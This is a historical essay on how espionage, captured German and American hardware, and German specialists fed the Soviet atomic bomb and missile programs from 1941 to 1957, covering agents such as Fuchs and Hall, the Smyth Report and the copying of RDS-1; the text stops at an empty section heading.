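# Espionage and captured technology in the Soviet atomic bomb and missile programs

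## The Soviet crash programs and the ways technology reached them

Between 1941 and 1957 the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb, a long-range bomber and the first intercontinental ballistic missile, with a good deal of foreign help. Spies passed on secret British and American reports about the bomb, Soviet engineers took apart American aircraft and German rockets, and German specialists worked in Soviet laboratories, many of them against their will. Historians still disagree about how much time this help saved. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, whose developers fear that rivals will steal their models or use the models' outputs to train cheaper ones.

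The Soviet Union built its atomic bomb and missiles through crash programs, which are weapons projects given first claim on money, people and materials so that they can finish as early as possible. Such a program usually funds several approaches at once, because waiting to see which one works would delay the project.

### From a small laboratory to a crash program

The atomic project began on a much smaller scale, with an order for a feasibility study. On 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, Joseph Stalin signed the State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352* (1942). It directed the Academy of Sciences to resume the uranium research that the German invasion had interrupted, and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The Academy was also to set up one special laboratory and produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can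 explode, for physics experiments.

Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old nuclear physicist, became scientific director early in 1943. He started with one gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 rubles, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). His Laboratory No. 2 had only 74 employees in April 1944, 31 of them support staff (Shamberg, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, 2001). In December 1944 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, took over supervision of the project from the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Work sped up only slightly. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov requested another 400 people for the laboratory, including support staff, the historian David Holloway said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). By then Moscow had held a secret British report on the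 feasibility of the bomb for more than three years.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned the laboratory project into a crash program. The decree created a Special Committee of nine men, chaired by Beria, with only two scientists among its members, Kurchatov and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa (State Defense Committee, 1945). It also put the committee in charge of the First Chief Directorate, in effect a ministry for the institutes, mines and factories that the bomb would require.

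The administrative clauses gave the program first claim on resources in the planned economy. The Special Committee decided how much money, labor and material the Directorate needed, and the state planners had to enter those amounts in the budget under a special heading. The Directorate's institutes and plants did not have to register their staff with the financial authorities. No outside organization could interfere in the work, or even ask about it, without special permission. The final article also put Beria, who ran the program, in charge of organizing foreign intelligence work on the uranium industry and atomic bombs.

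In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. Holloway cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people worked on the program in 1951: about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union, over 200,000 in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants. The Soviet Union made this effort soon after losing 26 or 27 million people in the war. The program still ran late. Kurchatov had at first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they could not meet the date.

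In April 1946 the *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11* (1946) turned one sector of Laboratory No. 2 into KB-11, the bomb design laboratory at Sarov, using "jet engine" as a code word for the bomb. Its chief designer was Yulii Khariton, a physicist with a Cambridge doctorate, whose position resembled Robert Oppenheimer's at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory.

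A month later, on 13 May 1946, the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) gave missiles similar treatment. It set up a Special Committee for Reactive Technology under Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's deputies, and required every ministry to treat missile work as a first priority. The Council called for 500 specialists from other fields to be retrained and at least 300 new graduates by the end of the year. The plan's most urgent task was to reproduce two German weapons with Soviet materials: the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany had fired at London, and the Wasserfall, an anti-aircraft missile. All Soviet research on long-range missiles at that time was based on captured German designs, as the historian Asif Siddiqi notes in *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*.

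Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko were the most important engineers in the Soviet missile program. Korolev became chief designer of long-range missiles at NII-88, the institute Stalin founded in 1946 to lead the field, according to NASA's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*. Glushko designed the engines.

### What a bomb project needs

The core of an atomic bomb is fissile material, uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which can sustain a nuclear explosion. Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms. Producing that material is the hard part, because more than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosion.

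There are two ways around this, and both begin with uranium ore. One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The two forms of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than one percent, so a plant must repeat a tiny separation a great many times. The other is to load uranium metal into a production reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can separate it from the uranium.

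The plutonium route requires a chain of factories. Kovalchuk and colleagues describe the Soviet complex in the Urals as a reactor, a radiochemical plant that extracted the plutonium from the irradiated uranium, and a metallurgical plant that purified it and shaped the bomb parts. Even the small experimental reactor that Kurchatov built beforehand in Moscow used 450 tons of very pure graphite and nearly 50 tons of uranium. Miners and builders far outnumbered physicists on Holloway's list because it took tens of tons of uranium to produce kilograms of plutonium.

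Designers then have to turn the material into a weapon. A gun-type bomb explodes by firing one piece of uranium-235 into another, each too small to explode alone. This design is comparatively simple, but it does not work with plutonium from a reactor, because some of the plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release stray neutrons. These would start the reaction while the pieces were still closing, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. An implosion bomb avoids the problem by using conventional explosives to compress a core, usually of plutonium, very quickly from all sides. It is much harder to design because the explosives must all push inward at almost the same instant.

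The first Soviet bomb, RDS-1, was an implosion bomb because the enrichment plants ran into trouble and delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks the first bomb would have been a gun-type weapon if they had delivered it earlier.

The last step is a test, which requires a site, a tower and instruments to measure the explosion. Some of these jobs can run side by side. A design laboratory can practice with conventional explosives while the reactor is under construction, but it cannot cast a plutonium core until it has the plutonium. The critical path is the chain of tasks whose total length determines the finishing date. The plants did not have enough plutonium for RDS-1 until the middle of 1949. The parts followed in August, and the test took place on August 29. Outside help shortens a project only if it shortens something on the critical path. A good bomb design that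 arrives years before the plutonium may save effort or prevent a mistake, but it does not bring the test forward.

Calculating how much time any help saved requires estimating what would have happened without it, and nobody can check that estimate directly. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence saved about a year, but they write for the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory and has an interest in protecting its own scientists' reputation.

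### What a missile project needs

A long-range missile needs an engine, propellants, a guidance system, an airframe to hold everything together and a warhead. It also needs a good deal on the ground, from pumps to radio stations. The way the USSR Council of Ministers divided the job in 1946 shows how many industries had to deliver:

| Part of the job | Responsible ministry |
|---|---|
| Liquid-fuel missiles as a whole | Armament |
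| Rocket engines, aerodynamic research | Aviation industry |
| Fuels and oxidizers | Chemical industry |
| Radio guidance | Electrotechnical industry |
| Gyroscopes and stabilization | Shipbuilding |
| Launch equipment, pumps, compressors | Machine and instrument building |
| Fuses and powder | Agricultural machine building |

(The last of these had inherited the wartime munitions factories, which is why a ministry for farm machinery was making fuses.)

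A failure in any one of these parts can lose the whole missile, and each part is harder to get right as the range grows. The V-2 flew about 300 kilometers. In February 1953 the USSR Council of Ministers' *On the Plan of Scientific-Research Work on Long-Range Missiles in 1953-1955* called for research toward a two-stage missile that would reach at least 8,000 kilometers. The result was the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Korolev led the overall design, Glushko the engines and Nikolai Pilyugin the control system, according to RussianSpaceWeb. On its first launch on 15 May 1957, the R-7 flew well for 70 seconds and then left its planned path. It covered its full range that August.

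One large advantage of copying missiles rather than atomic bombs was that the Red Army could collect V-2s and pieces of V-2s in the field. Soviet engineers could then reverse engineer them, which means working out how to make something by taking a finished example apart. They never had an American atomic bomb to study this way, though they did have papers about one.

### How technology crossed the border

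Documents from spies are the best-known kind of help, but they were of little use until someone competent read them and the authorities believed that person. The first important one was the report of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. It reached Moscow in October 1941 but went unused for about a year. The Germans were approaching the capital, and Beria suspected that the British had planted the material. When Kurchatov read it in late 1942, he judged that good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his Soviet colleagues had thought.

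Some of the most useful information came from open publications. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, published a paper on how to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Peierls and Otto Frisch built on it in the secret memorandum that led to the MAUD committee. Khariton and Zeldovich read the same paper and used it for their own estimate of 10 kilograms. In August 1945 the American government published much more in the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program. The young physicist Georgy Flerov had already inferred from the disappearance of fission papers from British, American and German journals that other countries must be working on a weapon, and he had written to Stalin to say so.

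Captured materials helped more directly, since they could go straight into a factory or reactor. The main example is the roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide that a Soviet team including Khariton found in Germany in 1945, when the Soviet Union had hardly begun to look for uranium of its own.

The Soviet Union acquired foreign machines by capture and by purchase. It copied American B-29 bombers that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944 to produce the Tu-4 bomber, and it bought Nene jet engines from Britain. The missile decree of 1946 provided for ordering laboratory equipment from Germany as war reparations, and for a commission that could buy up to 2 million dollars' worth in the United States. A finished machine proves that its parts fit and work together, which no drawing can do, but it does not show how the maker produced the alloys or how many earlier attempts failed.

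Foreign specialists could fill part of that gap because they brought tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or by working beside others and which documents do not fully convey. In 1946 the USSR Council of Ministers ordered Soviet specialists to work alongside each German missile specialist to gain experience. Most of these Germans were still in Germany then, and Soviet forces moved many of them to the Soviet Union that October. About 200 Germans went to the Soviet Union for the atomic program, where some worked on enrichment and others on uranium metal.

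Several kinds of help often arrived together. In eastern Germany, the Red Army captured launch sites, rockets, supporting systems, factories and scientists, according to the US National Security Agency's *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)*. *The Struggle for German Military Equipment in the Period 1944–1946* (Wang, 2017) traces the Soviet search for V-2 technology back to 1944 in Poland. It is hard to tell how much of the progress on missiles came from the hardware and how much from the people who could explain it.

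Hiroshima also helped the Soviet program by proving, without any espionage, that an atomic bomb could be built. Soviet intelligence had told the leadership in advance that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945. Its reports gave the date as 10 July, six days too early, and the expected yield as 5 kilotons, about a quarter of the real figure. Stalin did not make the bomb his first priority until Hiroshima prompted him to. It is difficult to tell how much he was moved by the proof that the weapon worked and how much by the threat, because the bombing also convinced him, as Shamberg writes, that the Americans would use the bomb to dictate terms to him. The end of the war that same month also freed people and factories.

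### Chronology, 1941 to 1957

The dates below for the atomic project come mainly from Kovalchuk and colleagues, whose chronology is better for the Soviet side than for the American side. The dates for the R-7 come mainly from Siddiqi.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1941 | Germany invades; Soviet uranium research largely stops |
| October 1941 | The MAUD report reaches Moscow |
| 28 September 1942 | Stalin orders a feasibility study of a uranium bomb |
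| April 1943 | Laboratory No. 2 opens under Kurchatov |
| 1944 | American B-29s land in the Soviet Far East; the search for V-2 technology begins |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin creates the Special Committee and the First Chief Directorate |
| April and May 1946 | KB-11 begins as a separate bureau; the missile decree follows |
| October 1946 | Soviet forces move German missile specialists to the Soviet Union |
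| 25 December 1946 | Kurchatov starts the first Soviet reactor, F-1 |
| 1947 | The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flies |
| June 1948 | The first production reactor reaches its design power |
| Autumn 1948 | The R-1, the Soviet-built copy of the V-2, first flies |
| 29 August 1949 | Test of RDS-1, the first Soviet atomic bomb |
| February 1953 | Stalin approves research toward an intercontinental missile |
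| August 1953 | First Soviet test of a hydrogen bomb |
| May 1957 | First launch of the R-7, which fails in flight |
| August 1957 | The R-7 flies over its full range |
| 4 October 1957 | An R-7 puts Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit |

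## What the atomic spies delivered and how the Soviet project used it

The MAUD report was the first of thousands of pages of secret British and American papers to reach Moscow. Almost all the material about the bomb went only to Kurchatov, who, Shamberg writes, needed special permission to show parts of it to Khariton and a couple of other senior people. Its usefulness therefore depended on what Kurchatov could make of it, and he had to get others to act on the information without revealing its source.

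### From an agent to Kurchatov's desk

The chain began with an agent who held an ordinary job in the British or American project. Security officers watched both the weapons scientists and the Soviet diplomats, so a courier had to carry the agent's papers to an intelligence officer working under diplomatic cover, who sent them to Moscow. The best-known courier was Harry Gold, an American chemist whom *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes as completely inconspicuous.

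Two Soviet services ran such agents. One was the foreign branch of the secret police, which historians often call the KGB even for the years when it had other names. The other was the GRU, or military intelligence. The two services shared very little information. The historian John Earl Haynes recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017) that the KGB spent years trying to recruit the American chemist Clarence Hiskey, who kept turning its officers away because he already worked for the GRU.

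Translators in Moscow put the papers into Russian. From September 1945 the secret police general Pavel Sudoplatov ran this work as head of Bureau No. 2, a section of the Special Committee. Kurchatov read the translations and wrote evaluations noting what was new, what he doubted and what he wanted to know next. Intelligence officers turned his questions into assignments for agents abroad. Kurchatov also gave his own scientists calculations and experiments drawn from the papers, as if the ideas were his.

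One of Kurchatov's evaluations, from December 1945, covers most of this cycle. A Soviet physicist had gone to Copenhagen that autumn with a list of questions for Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised Los Alamos. Bohr was not a Soviet agent, and he informed Western intelligence about the visit. Kurchatov (1945) reported that Bohr had given a categorical answer about how the Americans obtained uranium-235, which completely satisfied Isaak Kikoin, the physicist who had supplied the question. Kurchatov thought Bohr's remark about how effectively a bomb uses its uranium needed theoretical analysis, and he named Lev Landau, Arkady Migdal and Isaak Pomeranchuk to do it.

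### The MAUD report and Beria's suspicions

Historians disagree about who gave the British plans to Moscow in 1941. Haynes and Holloway name John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised the British atomic work. Shamberg credits the first message from London to the diplomat Donald Maclean. Both men belonged to the Cambridge Five, a group of British spies whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in the 1930s. Cairncross is the more likely source, since the committee's reports came to his office. The first message from London described a meeting on 16 September 1941 at which British officials concluded that a bomb could be ready in two years.

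Beria distrusted the Cambridge Five because their information was too good, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. He thought the atomic reports were probably a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Stalin did not believe anyone could build such a powerful bomb, and he suspected that somebody wanted to divert scarce resources from the war.

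Hesitating to act on the reports was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. A false report about uranium would have been easy to write, and acting on it would have taken physicists, metals and electricity away from a war that the Soviet Union was then losing. The intelligence officers could not judge the physics, and secrecy kept the papers from the people who could. Those people were also busy with other work. Kurchatov, for example, was protecting warships from magnetic mines.

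Beria's commissariat had prepared a letter to Stalin by 10 March 1942. It summarized the British papers, reported that the British command considered the military use of uranium-235 solved in principle, and recommended coordinating all Soviet work on atomic energy. Beria sent Stalin another summary that autumn. By then Stalin had received separate information about German research, and the physicist Abram Ioffe had drafted the September 1942 decree that restarted the uranium work.

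Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* compares Stalin's handling of atomic intelligence with his disregard of warnings of the German invasion in 1941. In both cases he kept his distance from his intelligence services' findings. That nearly led to disaster in 1941, but it did little harm to the atomic project, which had so little to work with that an earlier start would have run into the same shortages. The decree of September 1942 called for a device to separate uranium-235 by 1 January 1943. In February only a draft of the device existed, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943).

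### What Kurchatov found new

On 27 November 1942, within weeks of first seeing the intelligence, Kurchatov sent Molotov an analysis of it and a plan. Kovalchuk and colleagues report that he wanted a special committee chaired by Molotov to run the work, with Ioffe, Kapitsa and the chemist Nikolai Semenov among its members. Stalin created such a committee only after Hiroshima.

Two memoranda that Kurchatov wrote in March 1943 are more specific about the physics. He sent them to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy head of the government who supervised the project day to day. In the first, dated 7 March, he singled out the British choice of gaseous diffusion to enrich uranium. This method pushes a uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter atoms cross slightly more often. The choice surprised Soviet physicists, who had expected a centrifuge to work better, and Kurchatov added diffusion to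 his program. He was also struck by British evidence that natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction in heavy water, a form of water that slows neutrons but absorbs few of them. Soviet physicists had considered this in 1940 but had too little heavy water to try it.

The second memorandum, of 22 March, dealt with what we now call plutonium. Kurchatov had noticed scattered remarks in the British papers suggesting that a reactor would produce a new element, and that this element might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. If so, the project could avoid enrichment, the step that looked hardest. He asked that intelligence officers find out what American laboratories had learned about the element.

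Khariton and the physicist Yuri Smirnov later wrote that Kurchatov wondered whether the papers reflected real research or had been fabricated to mislead Soviet science. Unlike Beria, he was a physicist and could check them by recalculating results or repeating measurements. It is hard to invent a long series of figures that agree with one another and with the laws of physics.

The spies were soon delivering more documents than Kurchatov could read quickly. By the middle of 1943 he was reporting on 237 documents about plutonium and enriched uranium. In September 1944 he spent a month on a preliminary study of another 3,000 pages, and on 29 September he wrote to Beria about them. He used the intelligence to argue for more support, contrasting the colossal scale of the work abroad with the state of his own project, which he called completely unsatisfactory, above all in raw materials and separation.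 Beria took over the project about two months later.

### The agents in the American project

The KGB had little success in the United States before 1944. Moscow learned the names of leading American scientists from Cairncross and sent a list to its New York station, which failed to recruit any of them. Robert Oppenheimer rejected every known approach. His former student Joseph Weinberg offered to help, but the FBI had bugged the house where he made the offer, and he lost his place in the project.

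The KGB also turned away a volunteer, Boris Podolsky, who had written a famous paper on quantum mechanics with Albert Einstein. In 1943 he gave the Soviet embassy a memorandum on gaseous diffusion and asked for a scientific post in the Soviet Union. He did not work on the Manhattan Project and did not want to. Haynes explains that the KGB already had access to good theorists in Russia and wanted people who knew how to turn the theory into a working bomb.

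Such people began to appear in 1944. The main sources on the Western projects were these:

| Agent | Position | Service | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Secretary to Lord Hankey, London | KGB | British committee reports, 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in Britain, New York and Los Alamos | GRU, then KGB | Gaseous diffusion, plutonium data, the design of the plutonium bomb, 1941 to 1949 |
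| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | KGB | Staff and work of the laboratory, the plutonium bomb, from October 1944 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | KGB | Explosive parts of the implosion bomb, from late 1944 |
| Russell McNutt | Civil engineer, New York | KGB | Access to designs for the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1944 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist, Montreal | GRU | Reactor research and tiny uranium samples, 1945 |
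| George Koval | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Ohio | GRU | Little known, until 1946 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Los Alamos | KGB | Unknown, from December 1944 at the earliest for Los Alamos |

Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in the 1930s, was by far the most important spy. Shamberg writes that after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, Fuchs went to the Soviet embassy in London, offered what he knew and refused payment. Haynes dates his recruitment to 1943, but Fuchs was already working on the bomb with Peierls in Birmingham in 1941. Late in 1943 the British sent him to New York, where he worked on gaseous diffusion. For his first meeting with Gold, in February 1944, Fuchs had to carry a book and a tennis ball, while Gold had to wear a pair of gloves and carry a third glove. The KGB, which had inherited these arrangements from the GRU, complained that it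 could not imagine anything sillier.

The Americans moved Fuchs to Los Alamos in August 1944, and the KGB lost track of him for months. Gold found him again early in 1945, while Fuchs was visiting his sister. At Los Alamos, Fuchs belonged to the scientific staff and could attend meetings of other divisions, so he knew something about the work of every major group. He returned to Britain in 1946, where he kept spying until 1949 and was also a source on the American hydrogen bomb. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

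Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union. He had no contact in Soviet intelligence and went to some trouble to find one while on leave in October 1944. His college roommate made the first trip to New Mexico to collect material from him. A KGB cable of 12 November 1944, which American codebreakers later read, records that Hall had already handed over a report on the laboratory and named its main scientists.

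The army happened to assign Greenglass's unit to Los Alamos. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a large network of engineers who passed industrial secrets to the KGB. Rosenberg recruited Greenglass through Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who could visit New Mexico without attracting attention. Rosenberg had also persuaded McNutt, another communist engineer, to take a job with Kellex, the company designing the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. McNutt disappointed the KGB by refusing to move to Oak Ridge. He had invested in a summer resort in New York State and did not want to lose the money.

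Nunn May worked on reactors in Montreal and had no contact with weapon design. In 1945 he gave the GRU a report and minute samples of uranium-233 and enriched uranium. A laboratory could measure the samples without having to trust him, but they were far too small to build anything with. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, defected that September and exposed him.

Koval's contribution is harder to assess. He was born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union with his communist parents and took an engineering degree in Moscow, where the GRU recruited him. He then returned to America and served in the wartime army, which didn't know about his Moscow degree. The army trained him as an engineer again and sent him to Oak Ridge to work on radiation safety, a job that gave him wide access to the plants. But far less has come out of the GRU's archives than the KGB's, and nobody outside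 Russia has shown what he passed on or whether Kurchatov used it.

### Why the news about plutonium mattered

The most useful fact from Los Alamos may have been that plutonium from a reactor splits spontaneously too often for a gun-type bomb. Soviet physicists understood spontaneous splitting very well, since two of Kurchatov's students, Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, had been the first to detect it in uranium. They repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays. They could not test plutonium this way because the Soviet Union had none. The cyclotron, a particle accelerator, that Laboratory No. 2 started in September 1944 could make only traces.

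More plutonium from the cyclotron would not have shown whether a plutonium gun would work, because it contains very little plutonium-240. This isotope forms when some of the plutonium-239 in a reactor absorbs another neutron, and it splits spontaneously far more often than plutonium-239. The Americans had been designing a plutonium gun and learned only in 1944, when the first reactor samples reached Los Alamos, that it would fail. They gave up that design and reorganized the laboratory around implosion.

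The Soviet Union had no reactor until the end of 1946 and no production reactor until 1948. Its designers could have spent those years on a plutonium gun that would never have worked. Fuchs's information was "totally new to them," Holloway says, because all they knew was that plutonium ought to be fissile. It is hard to say when they would have found the problem on their own. The small Moscow reactor began to make plutonium in 1947, and Flerov knew what to look for. But even if they had found the problem that year, they would have started work on implosion at least a year later than KB-11 actually did.

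### What Seborer could have known

Haynes and the historian Harvey Klehr first publicly identified Seborer in September 2019 as the agent the KGB called Godsend. He was a New Yorker who had studied electrical engineering and arrived at Los Alamos as an army private on 21 December 1944. His group developed test instruments and the circuit that set off all the bomb's detonators simultaneously. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that he had probably known more than the three other spies at Los Alamos and had played a crucial role in the rapid Soviet copying of the bomb.

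In *Oscar Seborer*, the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2020) disputes this. The laboratory gave technicians only the information they needed for their tasks, and Seborer almost certainly did not count as scientific staff. He would have known about the firing circuit, some methods of measuring a test and perhaps something about assembling weapons, but nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium and little about the physics of the bomb. Carr considers his access roughly equal to that of Greenglass, who knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how the laboratory cast them. Carr calls this information "merely supplemental" compared with what Fuchs supplied.

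Carr's case depends partly on the assumption that people followed the rules. He quotes a 1956 letter in which the laboratory's head of security confirmed that staff could leave safes open during working hours if an authorized person was watching. The official also thought someone with a limited knowledge of physics could have worked out the principle of implosion from material in Seborer's postwar division. So Seborer may have learned more than his job required. But Carr acknowledges that no one has found any record of what Seborer handed over. This gap weakens the newspaper's claim more than Carr's, because showing that Seborer played a crucial role would require knowing what he delivered and what Soviet designers did with it.

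The little evidence from the Soviet side suggests otherwise. Shamberg, writing 18 years before Seborer's name came out, reported that the designers of RDS-1 had intelligence on the nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it, which was Seborer's field. Seborer may never have passed on the circuit, or the papers may have reached Moscow but not the designers. Kurchatov or Khariton may also have given the designers the information without revealing its source, as they often did, and the veterans on whom Shamberg relied may never have known where it came from.

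### Why two accounts were better than one

At Los Alamos the KGB had a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist describing the same weapon. Haynes calls this an ideal combination because each saw the bomb from a different position. With only one source, the KGB could not easily have told whether he was accurate, exaggerating or working for the other side.

If Fuchs had misunderstood how some part of the bomb worked, Hall was unlikely to have made the same mistake, so a disagreement between their accounts would have shown Kurchatov what to check. To deceive him with a false design, the Americans would have had to discover both Fuchs and Hall and feed them matching versions. Hall also used different couriers from Fuchs, so Gold could not have tampered with both accounts.

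The KGB weakened this arrangement by sending Gold to collect material from Greenglass on one of his trips to see Fuchs, apparently because it had no one else available. The pickup succeeded, but in 1950 Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, Gold led it to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Rosenberg. Hall, whom Gold had never met, was never prosecuted.

Agreement between the spies could establish that the papers described the bomb Los Alamos was building, but not that the bomb would explode, since the whole laboratory might have been wrong. The American test of July 1945 and the bombing of Nagasaki, which both used this plutonium design, showed that it worked.

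### The Smyth Report as a textbook

The American government released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, so that the public could discuss atomic weapons and the project's scientists would know what they were free to talk about. Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote it, concentrated on the production of fissile material, describing the main methods the Americans had tried and the plants they had built. He left out how the bombs worked, including implosion.

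Soviet planners could use Smyth's book as a checklist of problems to work on. Anyone building a plutonium reactor would need to make very pure graphite, seal the uranium in metal cans, cool the reactor and handle dangerously radioactive fuel by remote control. Smyth explained why each of these was difficult and confirmed that the Americans had managed it, usually without explaining how.

Kurchatov also did not have to hide the Smyth report, as he did the stolen papers. A Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation in 1946. Only a handful of people received the spies' papers, but the thousands of metallurgists, chemists and plant managers joining the project, who had never studied nuclear physics, could use the report as a primer.

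Soviet readers went through the Smyth Report carefully. The first version included a remark that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which fission products absorb neutrons, had nearly stopped the American production reactors. Officials had the sentence removed before Princeton University Press published the report as a book, but the Soviet translators compared the two versions and kept the sentence in their translation.

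### Tasks without a source

Kurchatov could not tell his scientists why he preferred one method or doubted another. Many of them believed that a second Soviet group must be working on the same problem, and others credited him with remarkable scientific intuition. Holloway says that what looked like intuition often came from the intelligence. At KB-11, designers received general instructions from Khariton and had to justify each choice with their own calculations and experiments. They learned in the 1990s that they had been following an American design, and some found it hard to accept that Khariton had known.

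The secrecy protected the agents and made the checking more reliable. Scientists who know the expected answer may stop looking for errors once they reach it. When a team arrived at the American figure without having seen it, Kurchatov had real confirmation. But this meant the project had to repeat much of the work. Kovalchuk and colleagues think the intelligence would have been useless without these calculations, although it helped to set the direction of research and prevented some mistakes.

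In reply to a reader, Wellerstein pointed out that any estimate of the time the spies saved is uncertain, because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the information and redid all the work independently. Haynes puts more weight on the dead ends that the Soviet Union could avoid because the Americans had already explored them. The two views are partly compatible, since confirming a method that someone else has used successfully takes less time than choosing among five untried ones, even if the confirmation requires a full set of experiments. But this applies more to the bomb's design, on which the spies reported a great deal, than to the production plants, where Soviet engineers had to work out most of the details themselves.

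### Copying the American plutonium bomb

Khariton and Smirnov write that a sufficiently detailed description of the American bomb arrived in the second half of 1945, and that Fuchs was its source. KB-11's specialists had to do extensive experiments and calculations before they were satisfied that it was authentic. Kurchatov and Khariton then decided to use the American design for the first test.

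In an August 1992 interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, Khariton confirmed that RDS-1 was a replica of the American bomb and said that any other decision at that time would have been inadmissible. Former intelligence officers, including Sudoplatov, were then claiming that spies deserved most of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton's admission is more convincing because he had strong reason to play down the American contribution.

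The Soviets copied the American design mainly because they knew it worked. The Americans had already exploded two bombs of this type, and Khariton was under pressure to finish quickly. Shamberg writes that Stalin and his circle also doubted that Soviet scientists could produce a working design of their own and wanted them to use the American one. Failure could have been dangerous for the scientists. Veterans said that Beria had prepared a list of those who would be shot or imprisoned if the test failed. Nobody has found the list, and Holloway does not believe it existed, but the story shows what the scientists feared.

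RDS-1 was probably not an exact copy. Holloway points out that reproducing every detail of a foreign product can cost more than adapting it to local parts and materials. KB-11's staff still had to work out the theory of the explosion for themselves and determine by experiment how much plutonium the bomb needed. They also had to develop explosive charges that would compress the core evenly, detonators that would fire together, a neutron source to start the reaction and a fuse that would work at a set altitude. Zeldovich and Khariton led the theoretical work, and Flerov ran the experiments on critical mass.

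KB-11 could not do all of this alone, so in June 1946 the Council of Ministers gave parts of the job to other organizations, including an explosives institute, an artillery design bureau and a tank factory. The council's orders used engine terms as code words. Detonators were "spark plugs," plutonium was "heavy fuel," and uranium-235, which was planned for a second bomb, was "light fuel."

Under the original timetable, KB-11 was to have designs of the main parts by July 1947 and experimental models by that September. It missed both dates. In February 1948 the government accepted that the work was new and had met unforeseen difficulties, and moved the deadline for the plutonium bomb to 1 March 1949. KB-11's designers had solved their remaining problems by January 1949, more than three years after the American description arrived. They spent the months until August on tests while the plants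 were still producing the plutonium.

Beria remained suspicious to the end. Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched an American atomic test at Bikini Atoll in 1946 as an official guest, was observing the RDS-1 test from another post on the morning of 29 August 1949. As soon as the bomb went off, Beria asked him whether it had looked like the American explosion and whether Kurchatov was bluffing. Beria reported the success to Stalin only after Meshcheryakov reassured him.

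### The Soviet design of 1951

KB-11 was developing a better bomb before it tested its copy of the American one. Experiments on a Soviet implosion design began in the spring of 1948. In 1949 Zeldovich and three colleagues, Lev Altshuler, Yevgeny Zababakhin and Konstantin Krupnikov, reported that calculations and experiments showed it was better than the American design. KB-11 tested it in 1951 as RDS-2. That name had originally belonged to the planned uranium bomb, which may be why Shamberg says RDS-2 used highly enriched uranium. Other histories say it used plutonium and that the next bomb tested, RDS-3, was the first Soviet bomb to use enriched uranium.

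RDS-2 weighed little more than half as much as RDS-1 and was about twice as powerful, with a yield equal to 38,000 tons of conventional explosive. A lighter bomb lets an aircraft fly farther or a smaller aircraft carry the weapon. Khariton and Smirnov acknowledged that copying the American bomb, the safer choice for the first test, had slowed work on this more efficient design.

The success of RDS-2 proves that Soviet physicists could design an implosion bomb and improve on the American one, but not that they could have done so by 1949 without Fuchs. Four men wrote the 1949 report at a laboratory that had spent three years making, measuring and testing the parts of the American design, and whatever their colleagues learned from that work was available for the Soviet design too.

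## Finding enough uranium

The Soviet Union still needed uranium to make plutonium for a copy of the American bomb that its spies had described. The first two Soviet reactors together took about 200 tons of uranium metal. When Stalin ordered the crash program in August 1945, his government did not know where it would find that much, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. It knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and an old mine in Czechoslovakia that it did not expect to yield much.

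### The poor mines of Central Asia

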